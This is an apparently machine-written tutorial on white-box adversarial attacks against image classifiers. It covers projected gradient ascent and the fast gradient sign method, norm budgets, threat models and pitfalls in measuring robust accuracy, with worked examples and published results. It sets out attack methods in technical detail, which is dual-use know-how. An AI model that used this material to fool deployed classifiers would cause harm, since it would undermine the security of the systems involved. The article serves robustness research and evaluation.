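# White-box attacks on image classifiers by projected gradient ascent, and why they drive accuracy toward zero

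## What the attacker is trying to do

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In photographs, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they can compute a damaging change for each image separately. The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the image a little in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the limits. Most papers call this method projected gradient descent, or PGD, because they write it as descent on the negative of the error. Classifiers trained only on unmodified photographs tend to lose nearly all their accuracy under this attack.

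People run such attacks to test security, but also because random testing is bad at catching rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attack searches for failures directly, so it can test the worst case even where nobody expects a real attacker.

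### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small labelled photographs. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has red, green and blue values, which gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each number as a byte, a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The picture is a point x in a space with 3,072 axes, and a slightly altered picture is another point close by.

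The network passes these numbers through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. The weights, written together as θ, determine what each layer does. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. For example, if a three-class network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, softmax yields probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the label is "cat".

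Cross-entropy loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. It is the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, here −ln 0.705, or about 0.35. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If a change to the photograph swapped the first two logits, the loss would rise to about 1.35 and the predicted label would become "dog".

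The attacker wants the classifier to output a wrong label, but misclassification is a yes-or-no outcome that provides no gradient to follow. The attacker therefore increases the loss, which varies smoothly with the pixels and tracks misclassification fairly closely. A label cannot be wrong while the correct class has more than half the probability, so every misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, about 2.30, guarantees misclassification, because the correct class then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. An image with a loss between those two values may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

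Most of the evidence on ordinary models comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky lists ten classes for CIFAR-10 (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In this literature, "ImageNet" usually means the subset of a much larger collection that an annual recognition contest used. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count 1,000 classes in this subset, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in the version fixed in 2012. The organisers withheld the test labels, so outside researchers generally report accuracy on the validation images. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, so an attack that changes the prediction from one terrier breed to another counts as a success, just as a change from terrier to bus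 does.

### One backward pass, two gradients

A gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each adjustable number rose slightly. Training moves the model's weights against the gradient to lower the loss on a given set of images. The attack, described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry et al., 2018), keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. It needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, called the input gradient, which for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, one per colour value.

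Backpropagation computes both gradients. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers, applying the chain rule at each one. In a network with a single layer, where the logits are z = Wx, the whole calculation is short enough to write out. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. For the cat photograph this gives −0.295 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for ship. With dⱼ for the number belonging to class j:

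- weight gradient: ∂L/∂Wⱼₖ = dⱼ xₖ
- input gradient: ∂L/∂xₖ = Σⱼ dⱼ Wⱼₖ

Both lines use the same three numbers. Multiplying them by the pixel values gives the gradient used to improve the weights, while multiplying them by the weights and adding the results gives the gradient used to alter the pixels and make the classifier worse. A deeper network repeats this step once per layer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation computes the input gradient efficiently. In practice, software that can train a network can also compute the gradients an attack needs.

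### How far the image may move

With no limit on the change the task is trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. So whoever runs the test fixes a budget ε, the largest permitted size of the change, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring size. Take an image of three grey pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200 on the 0–255 scale, and change them to 103, 146 and 200. The change is δ = (3, −4, 0), and its size depends on the norm:

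- ℓ∞ takes the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 4.
- ℓ2 takes the straight-line distance between the two images: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- ℓ1 adds up the changes, again ignoring signs: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

These rules permit different changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 would also allow the change (4, 4, 4), because it doesn't limit how many pixels change. That change has an ℓ2 size of 6.9 and an ℓ1 size of 12, so an ℓ2 budget of 5 or an ℓ1 budget of 7 would rule it out. On the 0–1 scale, all these figures are divided by 255.

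The changed image must also remain an image, with every value inside the valid pixel range. The images that respect both the budget and the range form the allowed set, and the attacker's problem is to find the worst one in it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 for every value

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this form without the explicit pixel range. The attacker varies only δ. The weights θ stay fixed because the model has finished training, and the label y stays fixed on the assumption, stated by Carlini and colleagues, that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows. The attacker accepts any wrong label here, but one who wanted a particular wrong label would lower the loss for that label instead.

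### Two papers from 2013

The two papers that started this line of work both used gradients but posed the problem differently. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, first published in 2013 and put online again in 2017) fixed in advance the maximum distance an input could be moved. Its classifiers gave each input a score, high for malicious and low for legitimate. In a loop much like the modern one, the attack stepped down the gradient of that score and, whenever a step left the permitted region, projected the point back onto the region's boundary.

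They first tried the attack on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The target was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here took a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values. Each step changed the pixel values by a total of 10 grey levels, up to an ℓ1 limit of 5,000, or about 2.5% of the full range of all the pixels together. The attack reliably made the classifier label a 3 as a 7, although the altered digit looked only faintly like a 7.

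Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and brought the problem to deep networks. They left the distance open and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output a chosen wrong label l, with all pixels in range. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

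The first term penalises large changes and the second rewards progress towards the label l. The optimiser was box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses past gradients to estimate how the function curves, here with every pixel held between 0 and 1. A further search over the constant c then looked for the value that gave the smallest successful change. (When Carlini and Wagner (2016) restate the method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they write the first term as a squared ℓ2 distance.)

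"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports an attack that worked on every image tested. AlexNet, the ImageNet network that had set off the deep-learning boom the year before, classified a set of photographs correctly before the attack and labelled them "ostrich" afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two grey levels out of 255. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random sampling around an image will rarely find the right direction.

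This search took a lot of computation, because each image needed a full run of the optimiser for every value of c. Goodfellow and colleagues recall that this had made it impractical to train networks on adversarial examples, and their paper replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Most later attacks also went back to a fixed budget. This loses little, because anyone who can solve the fixed-budget problem can find the smallest successful change by trying larger and smaller budgets.

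### What a failed attack proves

Testers summarise an attack by the robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. They want to know the share it would classify correctly under every permitted change. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on that share.

Anyone can verify a successful attack by feeding the changed image back into the model, reading the label and checking the size of the change. A failed attack shows only that one search, from one starting point and with one number of steps, found no adversarial example. Another search might still succeed, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed set and the gradient gives the slope only at the current point. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can "never be certain" that an attack has found the worst example.

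Biggio and colleagues found an early example of this in their experiments on detectors of malicious PDF files. Simple linear detectors almost always failed after the attacker had added five to ten keywords to a file. Neural networks looked much more robust, but the search was failing. Far from the decision boundary, the networks' score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless files, the search could continue and the networks missed far more of the malicious files. Changing the attack can also greatly change the measured robustness of image models. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its robust accuracies as upper bounds, and its largest gap between its own attack and PGD, on an MNIST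 network, is more than 22 percentage points.

For small networks it is possible to compute the exact answer and see how much an attack missed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the question "does any permitted change flip this image?" into a system of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, which a solver can settle either way. They applied it to MNIST networks whose training had aimed at provable robustness, one for each ℓ∞ budget. Restated as accuracies, their error rates come to:

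| Budget ε (0–1 scale) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact share that no permitted change flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD missed almost no vulnerable images at the smallest perturbation budget, but at the largest it overstated the share of images that resist attack by nearly ten percentage points. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was most likely to miss an image when the image's nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

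Exact answers of this kind are still infeasible for most networks of practical size. The networks in the table had fewer than 5,000 nonlinear units each, and checking one of them on the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. Proving robustness for as many images as possible and leaving the rest undecided takes less computation and gives a lower bound, called the certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and notes that the latter can never be lower than the former. The exact robust accuracy lies between the two.

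For a model that is supposed to be robust, the gap between those bounds can leave open whether it really is robust. The gap matters much less for standardly trained models, which saw only unmodified data in training. If an attack reduces such a model's accuracy to 1%, the share of images it classifies correctly under every permitted change is between 0% and 1%, so no stronger attack or better proof could change the conclusion that the model is not robust.

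## Choosing the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows

Before computing any gradient, the tester has to set the limits within which the model's robustness will be judged. Security researchers call the full set of assumptions about the attacker a threat model. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here the goal is any wrong label, the capabilities are set by a norm and a budget, and the knowledge is complete. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. If someone claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds 1.5 may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

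### What each norm permits

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by at most eight levels on the 0–255 scale. The result tends to be faint noise over the whole picture.

An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, the attacker could change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 grey levels each, or a single value by 127. Because the changes are squared, doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the sum.

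Under an ℓ1 budget, changing a colour value by one grey level uses the same amount of the budget in any pixel. The attacker gains most by changing the pixels to which the loss is most sensitive, so ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to few pixels. An ℓ1 budget of 10 would let the attacker take ten colour values from zero to full brightness, or change all 3,072 values by 0.8 of a grey level. Some papers also use ℓ0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as altered if any of its three colours changes. Because a count has no useful gradient, their ℓ0 attack runs an ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least.

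To convert between norms, suppose that all n values change by the full ε. The change then has an ℓ2 length of ε√n and an ℓ1 length of εn:

- CIFAR-10, 3,072 values: (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74
- ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, 150,528 values: (4/255) × √150,528 = 6.09

| Budget | Largest change to one value, in grey levels | Greatest ℓ2 length | Greatest ℓ1 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 8/255, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1.74 | 96 |
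| ℓ2 of 0.5, CIFAR-10 | 127 | 0.5 | 28 |
| ℓ∞ of 4/255, ImageNet | 4 | 6.09 | 2,361 |

The ImageNet budget per value is half the CIFAR-10 one, but the ℓ2 length is 3.5 times as large because the image has 49 times as many values. Inception v3 takes larger images, of 299 × 299 pixels, for which the same 4/255 budget gives an ℓ2 length of 8.12.

The sizes of budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is numerically about sixteen times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, but neither allowed set contains the other. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight grey levels meets the ℓ∞ budget but exceeds the ℓ2 budget more than threefold, while changing a single value by 100 levels stays within the ℓ2 budget but far exceeds the ℓ∞ one. A model's robust accuracy under one budget doesn't determine its robust accuracy under the other.

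### How large the budget should be

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, is the common reference point. It uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier papers, reasoning that no permitted change should alter the true label. Mądry and colleagues had already used a budget of eight grey levels (8/255) on CIFAR-10 in 2017, with an allowed set meant to capture perceptual similarity.

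Budgets on ImageNet have varied more. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, and Dong and colleagues list several ImageNet defences designed for 16/255, four times the RobustBench figure. These budgets look more like conventions than measurements of human eyesight.

A principled argument supports a much smaller budget of about one grey level. An 8-bit image file discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a classifier should not respond to a smaller change. A budget of eight grey levels needs the looser argument that a person would still give the picture the same label, and the size of budget this justifies depends on the pictures. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so researchers have used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 there, and 0.3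 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is too large for a meaningful test. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can move every pixel to 0.5 and turn any image into the same uniform grey rectangle. The classifier must give that rectangle a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%. Mądry and colleagues use this argument to dismiss an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That paper used only a one-step attack, which evidently failed to find the grey rectangle.

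A similar limit applies to ℓ2. Carlini and colleagues report that the median MNIST digit is less than 9 away from some digit with a different label. The image halfway between two such digits is within 4.5 of both, and a classifier can give it the correct label for only one of them.

### Pixel range, normalisation and rounding

One of several mistakes that can change the budget unnoticed is ignoring the limits of the pixel range. A colour value of 252 can rise by only three levels, whatever the budget, and a black MNIST background can only get lighter. An attack that ignores these limits may count successes on inputs that no image file can store. Most attacks clip the values to the valid range. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack instead writes each value as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searches over w.

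Normalisation also causes confusion about the budget. Software commonly subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation before the first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the raw pixels becomes about 0.125 on the normalised values. A tester who mistakenly applies 8/255 to the normalised values lets each pixel change by only two grey levels, so the model will look more robust than it is.

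Published budgets also depend on how the images were scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues give a budget of 0.007 for their ImageNet demonstration, which is one grey level after the network's own conversion of the image but would be nearly two on the 0–1 scale. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than the 25 grey levels it would be on the 0–1 scale.

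The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues standardises each image separately, so a fixed distance in standardised units covers more grey levels in a high-contrast photograph than in a low-contrast one. Treating normalisation as the first layer of the model avoids this problem, because the attacker then works on raw pixels and backpropagation accounts for the conversion. Stating the scale also helps. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, always give budgets in grey levels from 0 to 255.

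Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, but saving the image rounds them to whole grey levels, which erases any change smaller than half a level. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of length 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, each value moves by a third of a grey level, and rounding restores the original picture.

Carlini and Wagner round every image before deciding whether the attack succeeded. If rounding weakens an attack, they can repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their experiments. They say earlier work mostly ignored this problem, with little harm at budgets like 0.1, but their own changes were far smaller. In one extreme case on ImageNet, they made Inception v3 misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. If the original image came from an 8-bit file, rounding can't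 push a change past an ℓ∞ budget that is a whole number of grey levels. But it can increase the ℓ2 size of a change, so the tester should measure the ℓ2 distance again after rounding.

### What full knowledge includes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the training settings its developers chose). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box assumptions are very strong, but justify them as a way to test a system against the worst case. Projected gradient ascent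 needs the architecture and weights but not the training data.

A white-box attacker needs to know everything that happens between the image file and the label. That includes resizing, normalisation and any step the developers added as a defence, such as compressing the image to remove small changes. A tester who attacks the bare network and then feeds the results through the compression has tested an attacker who didn't know about the compression. That isn't a white-box test under NIST's definition, which includes adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the defence in mind.

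The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers still keep their keys secret, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defender similar small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Random noise that the model draws afresh for each input qualifies, as long as the attacker knows its distribution. A single random vector that the model adds to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output they expected from the one they observed. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard. Such a model may classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so robust accuracy no longer means quite the same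 thing.

Few outsiders will have a company's weights, but an attacker without them can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. Carlini and Wagner call full access a "conservative and realistic" assumption for this reason. A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can. A model that resists every white-box attack within a budget therefore resists every black-box attack within that budget, but the reverse doesn't hold.

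### Whether norms describe real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the most thorough criticism of these rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argue that norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it can change pixel values by up to 255 grey levels where black meets white, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. Raising ε doesn't help, because images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original range from almost identical to visibly ruined.

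They also doubt that attackers need to make undetectable changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers will put up with it. A vandal who wants to fool a self-driving car could knock over a stop sign or put a bag on it, rather than alter it subtly as in the example common in the field's papers, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to change anything, because they can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier.

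Gilmer and colleagues supported this with an experiment on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best available defence at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they let the attacker change the background freely but kept the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no access to the weights, caused an error after a median of six queries. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar evidence from practice. A commercial detector of phishing pages had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than running any optimisation.

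Researchers who use norm budgets concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who is also one of the critics, call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but they argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Croce and colleagues likewise treat robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. Small budgets are also practical because researchers can give every image within the budget the original image's label, so a computer can score millions of attacked images without asking a person what each one shows.

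Gilmer and colleagues accept that advantage, and report that Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended the set-up as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. In their view, this had not happened by 2018. The best defences optimised the norm-based measure directly and did not seem to generalise to other threat models. Croce and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite later work in which norm-based training also helped against unfamiliar kinds of change.

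The criticism is strongest against treating high robust accuracy as proof of security. It is a weaker excuse for a model that fails inside the ball, because an attacker who can upload any image file can upload one of the permitted ones. This argument is weaker when the attacker can't set individual pixels. Someone who paints a road sign doesn't control the light, the viewing angle or the camera, and may be unable to produce the particular pattern of eight-level changes computed from the gradient. A failure in the digital test gives them reason to suspect that a physical attack exists, but they would still have to find one.

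## Taking one step: the fast gradient sign method

Once the tester has fixed a norm and a budget, the cheapest white-box attack computes the input gradient once and spends the whole budget in a single step. For an ℓ∞ budget this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. A colour value rises by ε if raising it would increase the loss, and falls by ε if lowering it would. The attacker then clips the result to the valid pixel range. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, plus another forward pass to read the new label.

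Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker computes 3,072 gradient entries but needs only their signs to choose the step. Other norms lead to different steps.

### Replacing the loss with its linear approximation

Close to the original image, the loss changes almost in proportion to the change in the pixels:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

*Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) derives FGSM by maximising the right-hand side within the budget. The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Unlike the original problem, this one has a short exact solution.

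An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each colour value by up to ε in either direction, regardless of changes to the others, so the attacker can maximise each term gᵢδᵢ of the sum separately. The term reaches its maximum, ε|gᵢ|, when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The size of gᵢ therefore determines how much the attacker gains from changing that value, but not how far to change it.

An ℓ2 budget limits the changes to all the values jointly. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and δ, so it is largest when δ points along the gradient. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best by changing only the value whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude, using the full budget on it.

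Take an image of three values with the gradient g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2), and a budget of 0.1 in each norm:

| Norm | Best step | Change to the three values | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.07 |
| ℓ1 | ε on the largest entry of g, with that entry's sign | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.06 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget could instead scale the gradient so that its largest entry equals the budget, which gives the change (0.1, −0.05, 0.033). Kurakin and colleagues include this variant in their list of one-step methods. In the example it raises the predicted loss by 0.08 rather than 0.11, because two of the three values change by less than the budget allows.

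Leaving out the sign is a worse mistake. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) gives the FGSM formula as ε times the raw gradient. A step computed from that formula would vary in size with the gradient, so ε would no longer be the budget.

The best step isn't always unique, as *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) explains. Where a gradient entry is zero, any change to the corresponding input value within the ℓ∞ budget is equally good to first order, and where several entries tie for largest, the attacker can split an ℓ1 budget among them in any proportion.

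Clipping an ℓ∞ step to the pixel range is harmless, because each value still moves as far as it can in the better direction, but clipping an ℓ2 step can leave part of the budget unused. The one-coordinate ℓ1 step fails at ordinary budgets, because a budget of 12 on the 0–1 scale, which is common for CIFAR-10, would push one colour value far outside the range.

Croce and Hein (2021) derive the correct ℓ1 step in *Mind the Box*. The attacker ranks the pixel values by gradient magnitude, moves the first as far as the range allows, then the second, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are drawn uniformly at random, the average number changed is more than twice the budget, so a budget of 12 would change more than 24 of the 3,072 values on average. This step is still sparse, but less so than the one given by the textbook formula.

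### The greatest linear gain

In the table, the predicted rise for ℓ∞ is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1), the rise for ℓ2 is ε times its ℓ2 norm (0.7), and the rise for ℓ1 is ε times its largest entry (0.6).

Mathematicians call the norm that appears on the gradient the dual of the norm that limits the change. The dual norm of g, written ‖g‖∗, is the largest value of g·v over all vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. Scaling v up to the budget multiplies the result by ε, so the greatest linear gain is always

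ε‖g‖∗

as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) also derives. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves the general case with Hölder's inequality, which says that g·δ is at most ‖δ‖ₚ‖g‖ᵩ whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting p = 2 gives q = 2, while p = ∞ gives q = 1 and p = 1 gives q = ∞.

A tester can use this result to predict, from a single backward pass, how much the loss should rise. Comparing the predicted rise with the actual rise after the step shows how well the linear approximation holds.

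### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a two-class classifier that computes a single score, s = w·x + b. It predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. For an image with the correct label y, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which rises steadily as ys falls. The input gradient is

g = −y · p · w

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. Since p is always positive, sign(g) is simply −y · sign(w), and FGSM lowers ys by ε‖w‖₁. By the dual-norm result, no change within the budget can lower it further. The loss depends on the image only through ys, so FGSM also reaches the highest possible loss, whatever the budget.

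The loss still curves upwards, so the linear approximation underestimates how much it will rise. But the step is exact because the best direction is the same everywhere. Clipping to the pixel range makes the score drop less, though the step is still optimal.

A failed FGSM attack therefore proves here that no permitted change can flip the image, which it can't prove for a deep network. So the robust accuracy measured with FGSM is the exact share of images that resist every permitted change.

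Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell the handwritten 3s in MNIST from the 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. The error rate exceeds the roughly 50% expected from guessing because the attacker knows each digit's correct label and pushes the score towards the other one. Before any clipping, every 3 receives the same pattern of changes and every 7 receives its negative, because sign(w) doesn't depend on the image. To a person, the pattern has no obvious connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

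This guarantee fails with more than two classes, even for a single-layer model. The gradient then combines the weights of several classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single change usually can't align with all of those weight vectors.

### The other results from 2014

The same paper reports tests of FGSM on three ten-class classifiers. The shallow softmax classifier has one layer of weights followed by softmax. A maxout network is a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. In the table, confidence is the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

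| Model | Data | Budget ε | Error after FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, a maxout network of this kind misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is on the scale of the preprocessed data, so the CIFAR-10 result is not directly comparable with modern ones at 8/255.

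The maxout network classified about one attacked digit in ten correctly, while the shallow classifier got one in a thousand. FGSM alone can't show whether the deeper network was slightly more robust or its loss was just less linear, which would make a single step miss more of its adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked models that people had hoped would resist. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained maxout networks hardly helped. The error was 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole group, and still 87.9% when it used only one member's. The attack raised the error of a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, from 0.88% to 97.5%.

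The exception was a network of radial basis functions, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored reference point. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those mistakes. Its average confidence on unmodified digits was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues used this contrast to argue that linearity makes models vulnerable, although radial basis function networks generalise poorly.

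### Steering towards a chosen label

To aim for a particular label t, the attacker steps down the gradient of the loss for that label instead of up the gradient for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

This raises the probability of t. Suppose again that a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for ship. Ordinary FGSM follows the direction (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035) in the logits, which lowers the score for cat and mostly raises the score for dog. With "ship" as the target, the direction becomes (−0.705, −0.259, 0.965), which also lowers the score for dog, even though "dog" would be the easiest mistake to cause.

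Kurakin and colleagues describe two ways to choose the target: take the class that the network considers least likely, or pick a class at random. An ImageNet attack that reaches the least likely class usually causes a more serious mistake than confusing two breeds of terrier. Neither method needs the correct label, so both avoid label leaking, in which a model trained on FGSM examples learns to recognise the correct label from the pattern of the change.

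A targeted attack is also less likely to succeed if the tester counts only images that receive the chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues instead report ordinary accuracy, so an attack that aims for "ship" and produces "dog" still counts as a success. The two counts can give very different success rates for the same attack.

### Why a full-size step can overshoot

The linear approximation is most reliable close to the original image, but FGSM goes as far from it as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Apart from clipping and zero gradients, every value moves by the full ε, so the image lands in a corner of the allowed set. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add the next term of the approximation:

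L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes with the input. Doubling the step doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term, so curvature that is negligible for a step of one grey level can outweigh the linear term at eight.

Suppose that moving every value by t in the FGSM direction changes the loss by 20t − 500t². The gain peaks at 0.20 when t is 0.02, or about five grey levels. At the full budget of 8/255 it is only 0.14, whereas the linear term alone would give 0.63. Beyond about ten grey levels, the step would leave the loss lower than at the start. The attacker could do better by trying several smaller step sizes in the same direction, each of which requires one forward pass and no new gradient.

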